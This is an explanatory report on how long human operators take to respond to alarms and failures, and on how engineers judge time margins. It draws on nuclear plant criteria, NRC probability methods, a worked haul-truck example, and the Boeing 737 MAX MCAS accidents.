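When another aircraft comes too close, the collision-avoidance system TCAS instructs airline pilots to climb or descend, which leaves them almost nothing to diagnose. Pilots are supposed to comply, and the system's designers assumed they would start to respond within five seconds. In a 2007 article, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared that assumption with radar records from the Boston area. They found that 13 percent of pilots responded as promptly and firmly as the designers had assumed, 63 percent moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and 24 percent moved in the opposite direction. Some of them may have seen the other aircraft and judged the maneuver unnecessary, but radar records can't show this.

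People take longer to respond to failures that come without instructions, and surprise makes their responses less predictable. In a study published in 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator on an aerodynamic stall, a sudden wind shift near the ground and an engine failure at takeoff. The pilots handled these events well and in similar ways when they occurred as they do in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly from pilot to pilot when the events came unexpectedly.

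Crash investigators faced the same problem after January 2009, when a US Airways flight lost both engines to birds over New York and landed on the Hudson River. They had pilots fly the emergency in a simulator to see whether the aircraft could have reached an airport. Those pilots knew about the birds in advance and turned back immediately, and about half of the attempts ended on a runway. In another attempt, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, because a real crew would need time to recognize the problem and choose a course. That attempt failed to reach an airport. The investigators assumed the 35-second delay rather than measuring it, but the comparison shows how much simulator results can overstate real performance when people know what is coming.

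Reactor crews usually have minutes rather than seconds to respond, and diagnosis can take up most of that time. In a study at the Halden research simulator in Norway, published from 2009 onward, 14 crews had to identify and isolate a steam generator after a burst tube let radioactive water leak into the steam system. The crews took roughly 10 to 21 minutes in the basic version, where radiation readings pointed to the leak. They took roughly 20 to 45 minutes in the harder version, where a steam line broke first and the usual radiation readings were missing.

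The crews had to isolate a leaking generator in both versions, so the additional time went mostly into dealing with the first failure and finding the second. The study can show how much a missing clue slows a trained crew, but it is less reliable for estimating exact times in a real plant, because the crews expected an emergency and used displays different from their own.

Operators can take even longer to respond in real accidents. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel indicated only whether the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took about two hours and 20 minutes to stop the leak, although they only had to close another valve in the same line.

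### Operators at a distance

A remote operator loses time to the communication link in both directions. If the haul truck's alarm takes a quarter of a second to reach the control room and the steering command takes another quarter to reach the truck, the operator has 3.0 seconds instead of 3.5. Analysts can correctly subtract this half second from the time available or add it to the time required, but they can easily leave it out of both when different teams study the truck and the operator.

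Satellite links are slower. Crews of large US military drones have worked with delays of a second or more, so a separate crew near the runway traditionally handled takeoffs and landings by direct radio.

The operator then has to make sense of a scene on a screen. In a 2017 laboratory study of how long this takes, Zhenji Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated clips of highway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct where the other cars were and how fast each was going. Longer clips helped people place the cars more accurately, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. The participants had nothing else to do and no car to control, so the study isolates the time needed to understand a scene. It didn't measure how much of that understanding an operator needs to act safely, which may be less for stopping a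 vehicle than for steering one through traffic.

When one person serves several vehicles, waiting can outweigh everything else. In an invented example, each vehicle needs help once every 30 minutes on average, at random times, and each request takes the operator 30 seconds. The average wait before the operator even looks at a new request is then:

Average wait = busy share × handling time ÷ (2 × (1 − busy share))

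| Vehicles per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 3 s |
| 30 | 50% | 15 s |
| 50 | 83% | 75 s |

An operator with 50 vehicles is five times as busy as one with 10, but the average wait is 25 times as long. Even 10 vehicles would be too many if they were haul trucks with 3.5 seconds to spare, because one request in six would arrive while the operator was handling another.

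The formula also assumes the vehicles run into trouble independently. If all 30 vehicles requested help at once, the last would wait 14 and a half minutes. Something like this happened to Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power failure put out traffic lights across the city. The cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

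Waymo's remote workers advise the car but don't steer it, so a car stands still while it waits for an answer. During the outage, late answers left stopped cars blocking traffic. The outage is good evidence that requests can arrive at the same time, but it doesn't show how fast a remote operator could prevent a collision, a task Waymo doesn't give its remote workers.

### What an average leaves out

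Volunteers in a take-over experiment know that they will have to take over. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers got a request every 30 to 45 seconds (Claims Journal, 2017). In 92 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, each volunteer went through more than one condition, and people were about a second faster the second time. A driver whose car has run without trouble for a year is probably slower to respond than a volunteer is, even on the volunteer's first take-over.

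Faster responses are not necessarily safer. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers averaged 2.25 seconds in very urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in calm ones, but several studies found that people in a hurry braked or swerved dangerously. In *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, Sekadakis and Yannis (2025) also found across 51 studies that shorter times were associated with harsher braking and steering, more wandering in the lane and somewhat more crashes. This is a correlation, and an emergency can cause both the quick response and the crash. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they found that urgent requests were associated with longer times, possibly because the two teams classified urgency differently. Both teams found that drivers take longer to respond when they have more time available.

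A driver who doesn't respond before the simulated collision has no take-over time, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the studies exclude such drivers from their averages. If eight out of ten drivers brake after 3 seconds and the other two never brake, the published average is 3 seconds.

Even a complete average gives little information about the slowest people. If nine drivers take 2 seconds to respond and a tenth takes 9, the average is 2.7 seconds. If only 4 seconds are available, the tenth driver crashes even though the average is within the limit. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that real take-over times typically include many quick responses and a long tail of slow ones. They warn against using the mean to set how much time a car gives its driver.

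Some engineers mistake the average response time for a safe minimum. The paper on the road tests of the two cars that warned half a second before leaving their lane describes the average of 2.72 seconds as generally considered the minimum for regaining control safely. Zhang and colleagues write that their analysis can't support a general rule about how much time is safe, because crashes depend on the extreme cases.

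Small experiments seldom catch very slow responses. In the road study by Pipkorn and colleagues, 30 drivers answered 120 requests, all within 10 seconds. When a test produces no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a rough upper limit on the true failure rate, with 95 percent confidence. Here the limit is 3 ÷ 120, or one request in 40, which is too low because four responses from the same person are not independent. A limit of one in 1,000 would require at least 3,000 requests with no response over 10 seconds.

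## Judging whether the margin is enough

The haul truck's operator has 3.5 seconds to correct the steering. If a typical operator needs 2 seconds, the time margin is 1.5 seconds, but a slower operator may still respond too late. To allow for slower operators, engineers can rely on a person only when the design leaves some minimum time to respond, time real crews and require extra time beyond what they measure, or estimate how often a response will come too late.

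### Fixed minimum times

A fixed minimum lets designers decide before there is a control room to test or a crew to time. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a General Electric conference paper, designers did this with the timing rules in the 1984 edition of the US nuclear standard ANS-58.8, using them to decide whether an operator should start a safety system or the system should start automatically.

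The American Nuclear Society published the next edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, in 1994. Designers looked up a minimum diagnosis time for the type of plant condition and added an interval for carrying out the action, with separate intervals for work outside the control room. In a hypothetical case where the minimums were 10 minutes for diagnosis and 5 for action, and the reactor needed cooling water within 12 minutes, the pump would have to start automatically, even if every crew could start it in 6.

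The standard set its minimums longer than operators were expected to need to act correctly, and the difference was the safety margin. The size of that margin for a particular action is unknown. According to the NRC's fire report, staff looking for data on manual actions during fires found the standard's data limited and too broad. The intervals were probably too cautious for most of those actions and lacked a clear enough technical basis. In its 2016 guidance, the NRC still accepts the standard's method of breaking a task into parts, but warns that engineers validated the intervals on analog controls.

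To supply better data, Oak Ridge National Laboratory had 24 crews of operators from three utilities run ten exercises in a reactor simulator while a computer recorded their response times. The study covered many crews but few kinds of emergency, and a response time measured in one kind may not apply to another.

The American Nuclear Society published the current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants*, in 2019 and reaffirmed it in 2024. It covers methods for identifying, calculating, validating, tracking and documenting the time requirements of manual actions, which is closer to gathering evidence for each action than to looking up one number for all of them.

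Other regulators, including those behind the German nuclear rules and British assessment principles, start from the expectation that a plant will protect itself for about the first 30 minutes after a fault. This gives the crew time to work out what happened and correct a first mistake. But 30 minutes is too short for some tasks and longer than necessary for others. Some crews in the Halden simulator study needed up to 45 minutes, while closing a clearly marked valve might take two.

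The NRC also uses a figure of 30 minutes, but applies it to the margin. If a crew has 40 minutes and needs 15, the action satisfies a 30-minute rule on time available, but the margin is only 25 minutes, so NRC reviewers would examine the action more closely. The NRC has set no time beyond which an action is exempt from review, because an operator who can't reach a valve can't operate it, even with several hours available.

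These minimums cannot help a designer of cars or haul trucks choose between designs, because applied literally they would rule out every design that relies on a driver.

### Credit for answering an alarm

Chemical plants and refineries combine a minimum time with a standard failure probability. In layer of protection analysis, engineers estimate how often something starts to go wrong, then multiply by the chance that each independent protection fails. They usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm fails one time in 10. If a cooling failure happens once every 10 years and the only protection is an alarm, they expect a mishap once every 100 years. Adding an independent automatic shutdown that fails one time in 100 reduces that to once every 10,000 years.

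To earn this credit, the alarm must not depend on the equipment whose failure it signals, and the operator must have a written response procedure, training in it, and enough time to carry it out. Companies commonly ask for 10 to 30 minutes, depending partly on whether the operator has to leave the control room.

The 0.1 failure probability has to cover everything from the sensor to the final valve. If the equipment fails one time in 50, it works 98 percent of the time, and the operator must succeed in 0.90 ÷ 0.98 = 92 percent of those cases. The operator can fail only about one time in 12. In its alarm guide, EEMUA recommends against claiming a failure probability below 0.01 for any operator action, however simple the action is and however many alarms prompt it.

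Extra alarms often add less protection than multiplying their credits would imply. Two alarms with a credit of 0.1 each would together give 0.01, but the same operator has to answer both. An operator who has left the room will miss both, and one flooded with other alarms, as at Milford Haven, may too. Analysts therefore normally allow a single credit for both alarms unless different people would respond.

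The rule also has an abrupt cutoff. Under a ten-minute minimum, an operator with 9 minutes gets no credit and one with 11 gets the full tenfold reduction, although their chances of success are probably almost the same. An operator with five hours gets no more credit than the one with 11 minutes. Such a crude rule is tolerable for screening hundreds of scenarios to find the few that need closer study, but it is a poor basis for accepting a design that barely passes.

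### Timing real crews

The predecessor to the NRC's 2016 guidance covered operators who must take over when a common fault disables a plant's digital protection systems, a problem close to the subject of MIL-STD-882E. The NRC then extended the method to any manual action important to safety. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* lists that revision as the latest.

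The applicant starts with a task analysis, estimating the time for each step using interviews, mock-ups, computer models or expert panels. The applicant must assume the smallest crew the plant's license allows, then choose a margin and justify it. One acceptable margin is the longest time the crew would need to recover from any single credible mistake, such as starting the wrong pump.

A separate group then checks the estimate, for example by walking through the procedure at a mock-up. Using different people helps expose assumptions the analysts never wrote down. If the margin is under 30 minutes, this group should use at least two methods.

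Next come timed trials. Every operating crew faces the event in real time in a simulator that reproduces the plant's control room, and operators carry out any work elsewhere on the actual equipment or an accurate copy. For failures of digital protection systems, the trials should include several kinds of software failure as well as failed displays. The crews must pass two tests:

- Their average time is no longer than the analysts' estimate.
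- Each crew's own time, plus the margin, is shorter than the time available.

Suppose the analysts estimate that an action takes 12 minutes, set a margin of 6 minutes, and calculate that 25 minutes are available. Five crews take 8, 9, 10, 11 and 20 minutes. Their average is 11.6 minutes, so they pass the average test. The slowest crew finishes 5 minutes before the deadline, but its time plus the margin is 26 minutes, which is more than the time available, so the action fails. The applicant must change the design or the procedure and repeat the analysis and trials.

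After approval, the plant need not repeat the full trials, but it must monitor whether operators can still do the job in time and protect the relevant procedure steps from accidental changes. The NRC also wants the plant's designers trained to understand which equipment these actions depend on, since a designer who moves a switch could unknowingly add a minute to an operator's response.

Trials catch problems that a calculation would miss, such as two operators needing the same screen. But a plant has few crews, and even if all five crews had met the deadline, five successes alone could not rule out a 45 percent failure rate with 95 percent confidence. The response times are more informative than the number of successes. If every crew finished within 11 minutes of a 25-minute limit, a late response would seem unlikely, although this depends on how slow the slowest responses can get.

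### One crew and a fire

For manual actions during fires, the NRC assesses feasibility and reliability separately, whereas the simulator trials combine them. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in time during a demonstration, and reliable if any crew could complete it in time during a real fire. The NRC considered it impractical for every crew to demonstrate these actions within a yearly training cycle, so it allows one randomly chosen, established crew to show that an action is feasible. Extra time must then account for differences between crews and for everything the demonstration leaves out.

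A demonstration leaves out many of the delays an operator may face in a real fire. The operator may have to put on breathing apparatus, find a way around fire hoses, or turn a stiff handwheel in the smoke. The operator may also be on the far side of the plant when the fire starts.

In 2004 the NRC asked six experts how much extra time would be enough. In their first example, a fire might open relief valves and let water escape from the reactor, so an operator had to cut power to the valves by pulling their fuses. Finding the fire took 5 minutes. Assigning the operator, walking to the cabinet, pulling the fuses and reporting back took another 4. The plant had 20 minutes in all.

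| Expert | Extra time, first estimate | Extra time, after discussion | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 min | 10 min | 19 min |
| 2 | 6 min | 10 min | 19 min |
| 3 | 11 min | 12 min | 21 min |
| 4 | 6.5 min | 9 min | 18 min |
| 5 | 30 min | 18 min | 27 min |
| 6 | 1 min | 10 min | 19 min |

The organizers concluded that the group was converging on a factor of two. Doubling the 9 minutes gives 18, so the action would pass. But two of the six experts ended with totals above 20 minutes, which would make it fail. The experts had also heard each other's answers, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. In a second example, the operator pulled the fuses only after the valves had opened. Four of the six experts wanted 2.7 to 2.9 times the demonstrated time, though the experts were short of time and never revised their answers.

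The NRC planned to include a time margin in a rule that it later abandoned for reasons other than the margin. It published the factor of two as an example and warned against treating it as a requirement. The example is still useful because it shows that the extra time covers conditions a test may leave out. An applicant who has already tested the action with breathing apparatus and a blocked corridor needs less extra time.

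The NRC report also supports testing how long a job takes rather than guessing. In one extreme case, people estimated that a complex job would take 30 minutes, but a fairly realistic demonstration took nearly 90.

### The chance of being late

A probability calculation replaces the single time required with the whole range of times that operators might take. In its method for analyzing human error, called IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC defines the chance of being late as the chance that the time required exceeds the time available:

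P(late) = ∫ [1 − F(t)] × g(t) dt, for t from 0 to infinity

Here F(t) is the share of responses that take no longer than t, and g(t) describes how likely each value of the time available is. For every possible time available, the analyst takes the chance that the operator needs longer, weights it by how likely that time is, and adds up the results. If the time available is fixed, the formula shrinks to:

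P(late) = 1 − F(time available)

For the time required, the NRC recommends a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Such times are never negative, most cluster around the middle, and a few are very long. That matches what observers see in control rooms, where a small number of crews often take much longer than the rest. With a fixed time available, the calculation becomes:

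P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(time available ÷ median time required) ÷ σ)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. Fire Engineering gives the same formula for HCR/ORE, an older nuclear method that first subtracts the time needed to work the controls.

Suppose the haul truck's operators have a median response time of 2 seconds and a σ of 0.5. These are illustrative inputs, not measurements. At full speed the operator has 3.5 seconds:

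- ln(3.5 ÷ 2) = 0.560
- 0.560 ÷ 0.5 = 1.12
- 1 − Φ(1.12) = 0.13

About 13 percent of responses come too late. At half speed the operator has 9.5 seconds:

- ln(9.5 ÷ 2) = 1.558
- 1.558 ÷ 0.5 = 3.12
- 1 − Φ(3.12) = 0.0009

Only about 0.09 percent are late, or one in 1,100. The same sum works for the truck's other conditions.

| State of the truck | Time available | Late responses |
|---|---|---|
| Half speed, 3 m from the edge | 9.5 s | 0.09% |
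| Full speed, 3 m from the edge | 3.5 s | 13% |
| Full speed on a wet road | 2.0 s | 50% |
| Full speed on a narrow road | 1.5 s | 72% |

At full speed on a dry road, the typical operator has 1.5 seconds to spare, but the truck still goes over the edge after about one fault in eight. That is worse than the one-in-ten failure rate a refinery would normally allow for an alarm.

The calculation also shows that using an average time available can understate the rate of late responses. If half of the faults happen at full speed on a dry road and half on a wet one, the true rate is halfway between 13 and 50 percent, or about 32 percent. Using the average time of 2.75 seconds would give 26 percent. The NRC warns that using a single value for the time available makes the result too low. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference paper, makes a similar point about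 single estimates of the time required, which can hide differences among crews.

A factor-of-two margin can be judged in the same way. An analysis that the NRC cites gives a σ of about 0.28 for actions in nuclear control rooms. With that σ, if crews are allowed twice the median response time, about 0.7 percent of responses are late. With the truck operators' σ of 0.5, about 8 percent are late. If the one crew in a demonstration was faster than 90 percent of crews, allowing twice its time would leave about 12 percent of responses late even with a σ of 0.28. The NRC cautions that response times may vary more outside the control room, where the fire actions take place.

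### The THERP curve

In an older method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), the analyst does not choose a distribution. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 THERP handbook provides a curve showing the probability that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed an abnormal event, plotted against the time since a compelling signal that something is wrong.

| Time since the signal | Chance of no correct diagnosis |
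|---|---|
| 1 min | Practically certain |
| 10 min | 1 in 10 |
| 20 min | 1 in 100 |
| 30 min | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 min | 1 in 10,000 |
| About 1 day | 1 in 100,000 |

The analyst uses the time left for diagnosis to look up the chance that the crew fails to diagnose the problem, adjusts that chance for conditions such as training, and adds the chance of a mistake in carrying out the action. If a crew has 25 minutes and the action takes 5, it has 20 minutes for diagnosis and a one-in-100 chance of failing at it.

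The curve is quick to use and appears to support the 30-minute convention, but it rests largely on expert judgment. The handbook gives the 30-minute value an uncertainty factor of 10, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from one in 100 to one in 10,000. The curve also starts from the same values for easy and hard diagnoses. It is no use for a haul truck, because the mishap is over long before the curve starts to fall.

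IDHEAS-ECA is easier to adapt because the analyst supplies the times. The NRC has applied the method's time calculation to a confined-space scenario with 60 seconds available, which is closer to the truck's situation. This shows only that the formula can be used for short times and doesn't establish that its results are accurate.

### Errors that more time does not cure

An operator can respond quickly and do the wrong thing. The THERP curve mixes slow diagnosis with wrong diagnosis, but in IDHEAS-ECA the NRC separates lateness from error:

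P(failure) = 1 − (1 − P(error)) × (1 − P(late))

To estimate the chance of error, the analyst assumes there is enough time. The starting estimate depends on how good the information is, how familiar the situation is and how complex the task is. The analyst then raises it for conditions such as fatigue or poor displays. Feeling rushed is one of these conditions, because it makes mistakes more likely even when the crew finishes in time.

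Suppose the haul truck's operator picks the wrong truck on the screen one time in 100 and never notices. At full speed, the chance of failure rises from 13 to 14 percent, which hardly matters. At half speed, it rises from 0.09 to 1.1 percent, a roughly twelvefold increase. Slowing the truck further would then barely reduce the risk, and the mine would do better to improve the screen.

Operators can correct some mistakes if they have enough time. The NRC allows analysts to count on recovery if four conditions hold: the crew can still do the step correctly, something reveals the mistake, somebody is responsible for watching for it, and enough time remains. At half speed, an operator who steers the wrong truck might see that the alarm is still sounding and try again, but at full speed there would rarely be time to do so.

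Analysts can easily overestimate how much checking reduces errors. The NRC's basic error rates come from people who were already checking their own work or each other's, so lowering those rates further for checking may count the same benefit twice. People also tend to repeat a mistake that comes from a misunderstanding. At Three Mile Island, the indicator light that misled the crew at the start was still misleading them later.

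### How far to trust the numbers

A probability such as 0.0009 looks more certain than the evidence behind it. The NRC demonstrates this with an example in which half of the crews finish within 20 minutes and 95 percent within 24. The time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. Several standard curves fit those two values, and the choice among them changes the answer:

| Assumed shape of the time available | Chance of being late |
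|---|---|
| Fixed at 30 minutes | 0.00013 |
| Lognormal | 0.0029 |
| Gamma | 0.0029 |
| Normal | 0.0059 |
| Weibull | 0.025 |

The highest result is about 190 times the lowest, or almost nine times without the fixed value. The curves are similar for ordinary conditions but differ in how often the time available is unusually short, which is when late responses occur.

The haul truck's numbers are just as sensitive. The log-logistic, another common curve, can have the same median and 95th percentile as the lognormal but more very slow responses. It gives 12 percent late responses at full speed, compared with 13 percent for the lognormal, but 0.38 percent at half speed, compared with 0.09 percent. To tell the two curves apart at half speed, the mine would need several thousand surprise alarms to be confident that roughly four responses in a thousand, rather than one, took over 9.5 seconds. If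 the mine kept the lognormal but used the control-room σ of 0.28, the half-speed figure would drop below one in 50 million, too low for any experiment to check.

The lognormal is used in more situations than the evidence for it covers. The NRC paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate part of IDHEAS-ECA's technical basis. The laboratory drew on experts' experience of estimating the two times. It also compared four curves with recorded completion times, and the lognormal fitted best. Those times came from nuclear control rooms, and a curve that fits most of them may still fit the slowest poorly. Suh (2021) argues that existing time-based models are inadequate for severe accidents, where the physics of the accident makes the deadline uncertain.

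Defenders of the calculation can reply that this uncertainty often doesn't change the decision. Under every curve tried here, halving the truck's speed cuts the failure rate from at least 2 percent to well below 1 percent. The mine can act on that without knowing whether the slower truck fails one time in 250 or one in 1,100. The NRC recommends this kind of test, in which analysts repeat the calculation with different assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, they need better data or a design that depends less on the operator.

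Another reply is that the alternatives involve the same uncertainty. Someone who accepts a factor of two or a 30-minute rule also assumes that very slow responses are rare, but doesn't have to state how rare.

The Halden study tested such methods against real crews. More than a dozen teams of analysts predicted how the 14 crews would perform before seeing the results. One crew missed the 20-minute limit for the basic version of the leak, and seven missed the 25-minute limit for the version in which a steam line broke first. An analyst who read the THERP curve at 25 minutes without adjusting it would have expected fewer than one crew in 100 to miss the diagnosis. The comparison is somewhat unfair to THERP, because the crews also had to isolate the generator and lacked radiation readings that would have been a compelling signal. But an analyst who didn't foresee the missing readings would have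 had no reason to adjust the curve.

The teams were better at predicting which actions would be hard than at estimating how often crews would fail. Their estimated failure probabilities for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more. In a later American study, published in 2016, several teams applied the same method to the same tasks and still disagreed widely. Much of the disagreement came from how well the analysts understood what the crew would see and do. Neither experiment tested IDHEAS-ECA directly, because it is newer than both, but its analysts also have to judge the situation before they can enter any numbers.

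With 14 crews, the experiment could show that half of them fail a task, but it couldn't distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000. An engineer has good reason to believe a calculated failure rate of 13 percent if crews in a simulator are late about that often. For a figure like 0.09 percent, the engineer has to rely on the assumed curve.

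## Why some safety functions need a trained operator

The shape of that curve depends partly on what the operator has learned. MIL-STD-882E puts a warning display in category 2 if the operator must respond to it immediately with a "predetermined action". The operator has to know that action before the warning comes, because an untrained operator with 3.5 seconds to save a haul truck has no time to look it up in a manual.

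### What the operator learns in advance

An operator who has heard the truck's edge alarm during training knows what it means, but a newcomer may first wonder whether it is a fuel warning. Such doubts probably cause many of the slowest responses, so learning to recognize the alarm should make response times more consistent as well as shorter on average.

Learning which action to take saves the time an operator would spend comparing options, and can also increase the time available. The operator has 3.5 seconds to steer the truck away from the edge but only 3.0 seconds to brake, so someone who has learned to steer has half a second longer to act than someone who brakes by instinct.

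Practicing the action helps the operator find the right truck on the screen. This saves less time, but it also prevents slips.

Flight simulator studies from the early 1980s suggest that deciding what to do is the longest part of a pilot's response to an alert that requires immediate action. *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), a review for the Federal Aviation Administration, reports that pilots took two to three seconds to detect the message, five to six to decide what to do and one to two to start doing it, a total of 8 to 11 seconds. When an early version of the collision-avoidance system TCAS told pilots which way to fly, they responded in one to seven seconds. With a later prototype that gave 40 seconds' notice, pilots responded in less than two seconds on average. They also received several instructions during the session, so the notice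 and the practice may both have helped.

The lateness formula illustrates how much training might help the mine. The first row uses the invented figures given earlier for the truck's operators, and the other rows assume improvements that nobody has measured.

| Effect of training | Median response | Spread (σ) | Late responses with 3.5 s available |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 s | 0.50 | 13% |
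| Faster typical response | 1.6 s | 0.50 | 5.9% |
| Narrower spread | 2.0 s | 0.35 | 5.5% |
| Both | 1.6 s | 0.35 | 1.3% |

Reducing the variation in operators' response times helps about as much as making the typical operator 20 percent faster. A mine that tracked only its average response time would miss the improvement from reduced variation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up when the airplane was already flying nose-high. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The airplane had two sensors that measured the angle at which the wings met the air, and MCAS acted if just one indicated that the angle was too steep. Pilots could stop the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed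 high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

Boeing assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted MCAS activation as a "runaway stabilizer", an emergency they already trained for. The procedure is to hold the control column firmly, switch off the autopilot and automatic throttle, cut power to the stabilizer motor with two switches, and adjust the stabilizer by hand. If that assumption was right, existing training covered the failure, and pilots didn't need to know that MCAS existed.

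Boeing expected pilots to respond within four seconds, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The figure agreed with FAA guidance, but an international panel of regulators found no studies to support that guidance. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes the assumed four-second response as one reason Boeing rated the failure "major", a less severe rating than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

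Boeing had evidence that some pilots would be slower. In November 2012 an engineer told colleagues about simulator tests of the failure. One pilot, helped by teamwork in the cockpit, reacted in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the condition "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether pilots who knew about the system would respond quickly enough, or whether Boeing should assume that some would not. Six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 repeated the ten-second result, but the House committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA about it.

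Those documents linked the better outcome to "pilot training to recognize the runaway". Yet in March 2016, hours after managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote that the system was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated far outside normal flight. The FAA approved the request. Boeing also tried to persuade regulators not to require simulator training for MAX pilots, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*.

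The tests also left out most of what pilots would see and hear. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing moved the stabilizer in the simulator without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. In the real failure, the bad reading also made the captain's control column shake, a warning that the airplane is about to stall, and set off alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The shaking began around takeoff. MCAS worked only with the wing flaps retracted, so by the time it moved the stabilizer, the crew was already dealing with what looked like a different problem.

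The movement itself was also misleading. Boeing expected pilots to recognize a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway, but MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts of up to ten seconds and stopped whenever a pilot used the trim switches. Three crews faced this failure:

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first crash | Countered several movements, noticed the pattern, cut power to the motor and adjusted the stabilizer by hand | Landed |
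| Lion Air 610, October 29, 2018 | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, but not the last few completely | 189 people killed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 10, 2019 | Cut power to the motor with the nose still trimmed down, then apparently restored it | 157 people killed |

The first crew showed that pilots could save the airplane, though even they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Their captain turned the motor back on once, saw the problem return almost immediately, and cut its power again.

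The Ethiopian crew had more information because the FAA had ordered an expanded procedure in November 2018, after the first crash. It listed the signs of a faulty sensor and included an instruction to leave the motor's power off. The crew did cut the power, but this couldn't undo the movement that had already happened, and they had to keep pulling hard on the column. The flight recorder showed the motor working again about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

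If the stabilizer moved at a steady rate during a ten-second burst, a crew that stopped it after four seconds would have had to correct only 40 percent of the full movement. Responding later left the pilots with a larger correction to make and less time to make it.

### What regulators changed

CBS News reported in 2020 that Boeing had acknowledged its assumptions about response time were wrong. A year earlier, the NTSB had concluded that Boeing did not adequately consider how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots, and made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing redo the MAX assessments with every alert that could accompany the failure, have other manufacturers do the same for their airliners, and notify foreign regulators. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots' responses and write them into its rules. Finally,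 it recommended setting standards for displays that help pilots identify the most urgent problem, and then requiring them.

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, with changes to the airplane and pilot training. MCAS now compares the two sensors and acts only once per event. Pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. Before flying the MAX, every pilot must complete simulator training that includes a runaway stabilizer and a faulty sensor. European and Canadian regulators also approved a way for crews to silence a false stall warning, and in December 2022 the US Congress required Boeing to add this ability to the MAX fleet.

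A certification law that Congress passed in December 2020 requires aircraft manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can act on safety-critical functions without a pilot's command. It also requires certain pilot evaluations to include airline pilots with different levels of experience and pilots from foreign airlines. Before the law, manufacturers could rely heavily on test pilots, who diagnose problems differently from the pilots who will fly the airplane every day.

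FAA staff interviewed by Cardosi and colleagues welcomed airline pilots in tests but doubted the value of including foreign pilots, because differences in language, training and culture make the results harder to interpret. That is a fair concern when comparing two cockpit designs. But those differences are part of what a test should measure if it is meant to find out whether every crew will respond in time, and both MAX crashes involved foreign airlines.

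These evaluations typically use only two or three crews besides the FAA's own pilots. If three crews all respond in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In 2024 Cardosi and colleagues still found no valid way to predict reliably how pilots will behave in service, so the NTSB's request for better methods remains hard to meet. Manufacturers have continued to work on who should take part in tests, and GAMA, an aircraft industry association, published guidance on this in 2025, *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests*.

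### Practicing for surprises

Pilots handle an emergency well when it resembles their training. Gawron and Jones (2002) reported that all 40 pilots in their study recovered from a sudden wind shift, and attributed this to training. The same pilots did worse with other upsets. Few knew how to bank the aircraft to lower a nose that was too high, and very few thought to use uneven engine thrust to stop a roll. The comparison isn't decisive, because some of these upsets may be harder than a wind shift.

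In a 2013 experiment by Casner and colleagues, pilots did worse when an emergency came in an unfamiliar form than when the same kind came in a familiar one. They knew how to respond to a stall once they recognized it. In *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), Richard Geven, an airline pilot who worked on the study, said that ordinary drills don't give pilots practice at recognizing an emergency in its many forms.

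A Dutch simulator experiment published in 2018 tested whether varied, unpredictable practice prepares pilots for surprise failures. Twenty airline pilots practiced engine and rudder failures in an unfamiliar light airplane for about half an hour. Half practiced each failure several times in a row and knew what was coming. The other half faced the failures in mixed order, with different timing and winds, and often had to work out what had failed. All 20 then took a surprise test in which one engine lost power during takeoff and the rudder later became almost useless.

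| Result of the surprise test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average throttle near the minimum control speed | 19% | 56% |
| Average time to name the engine failure | 22.0 s | 20.5 s |

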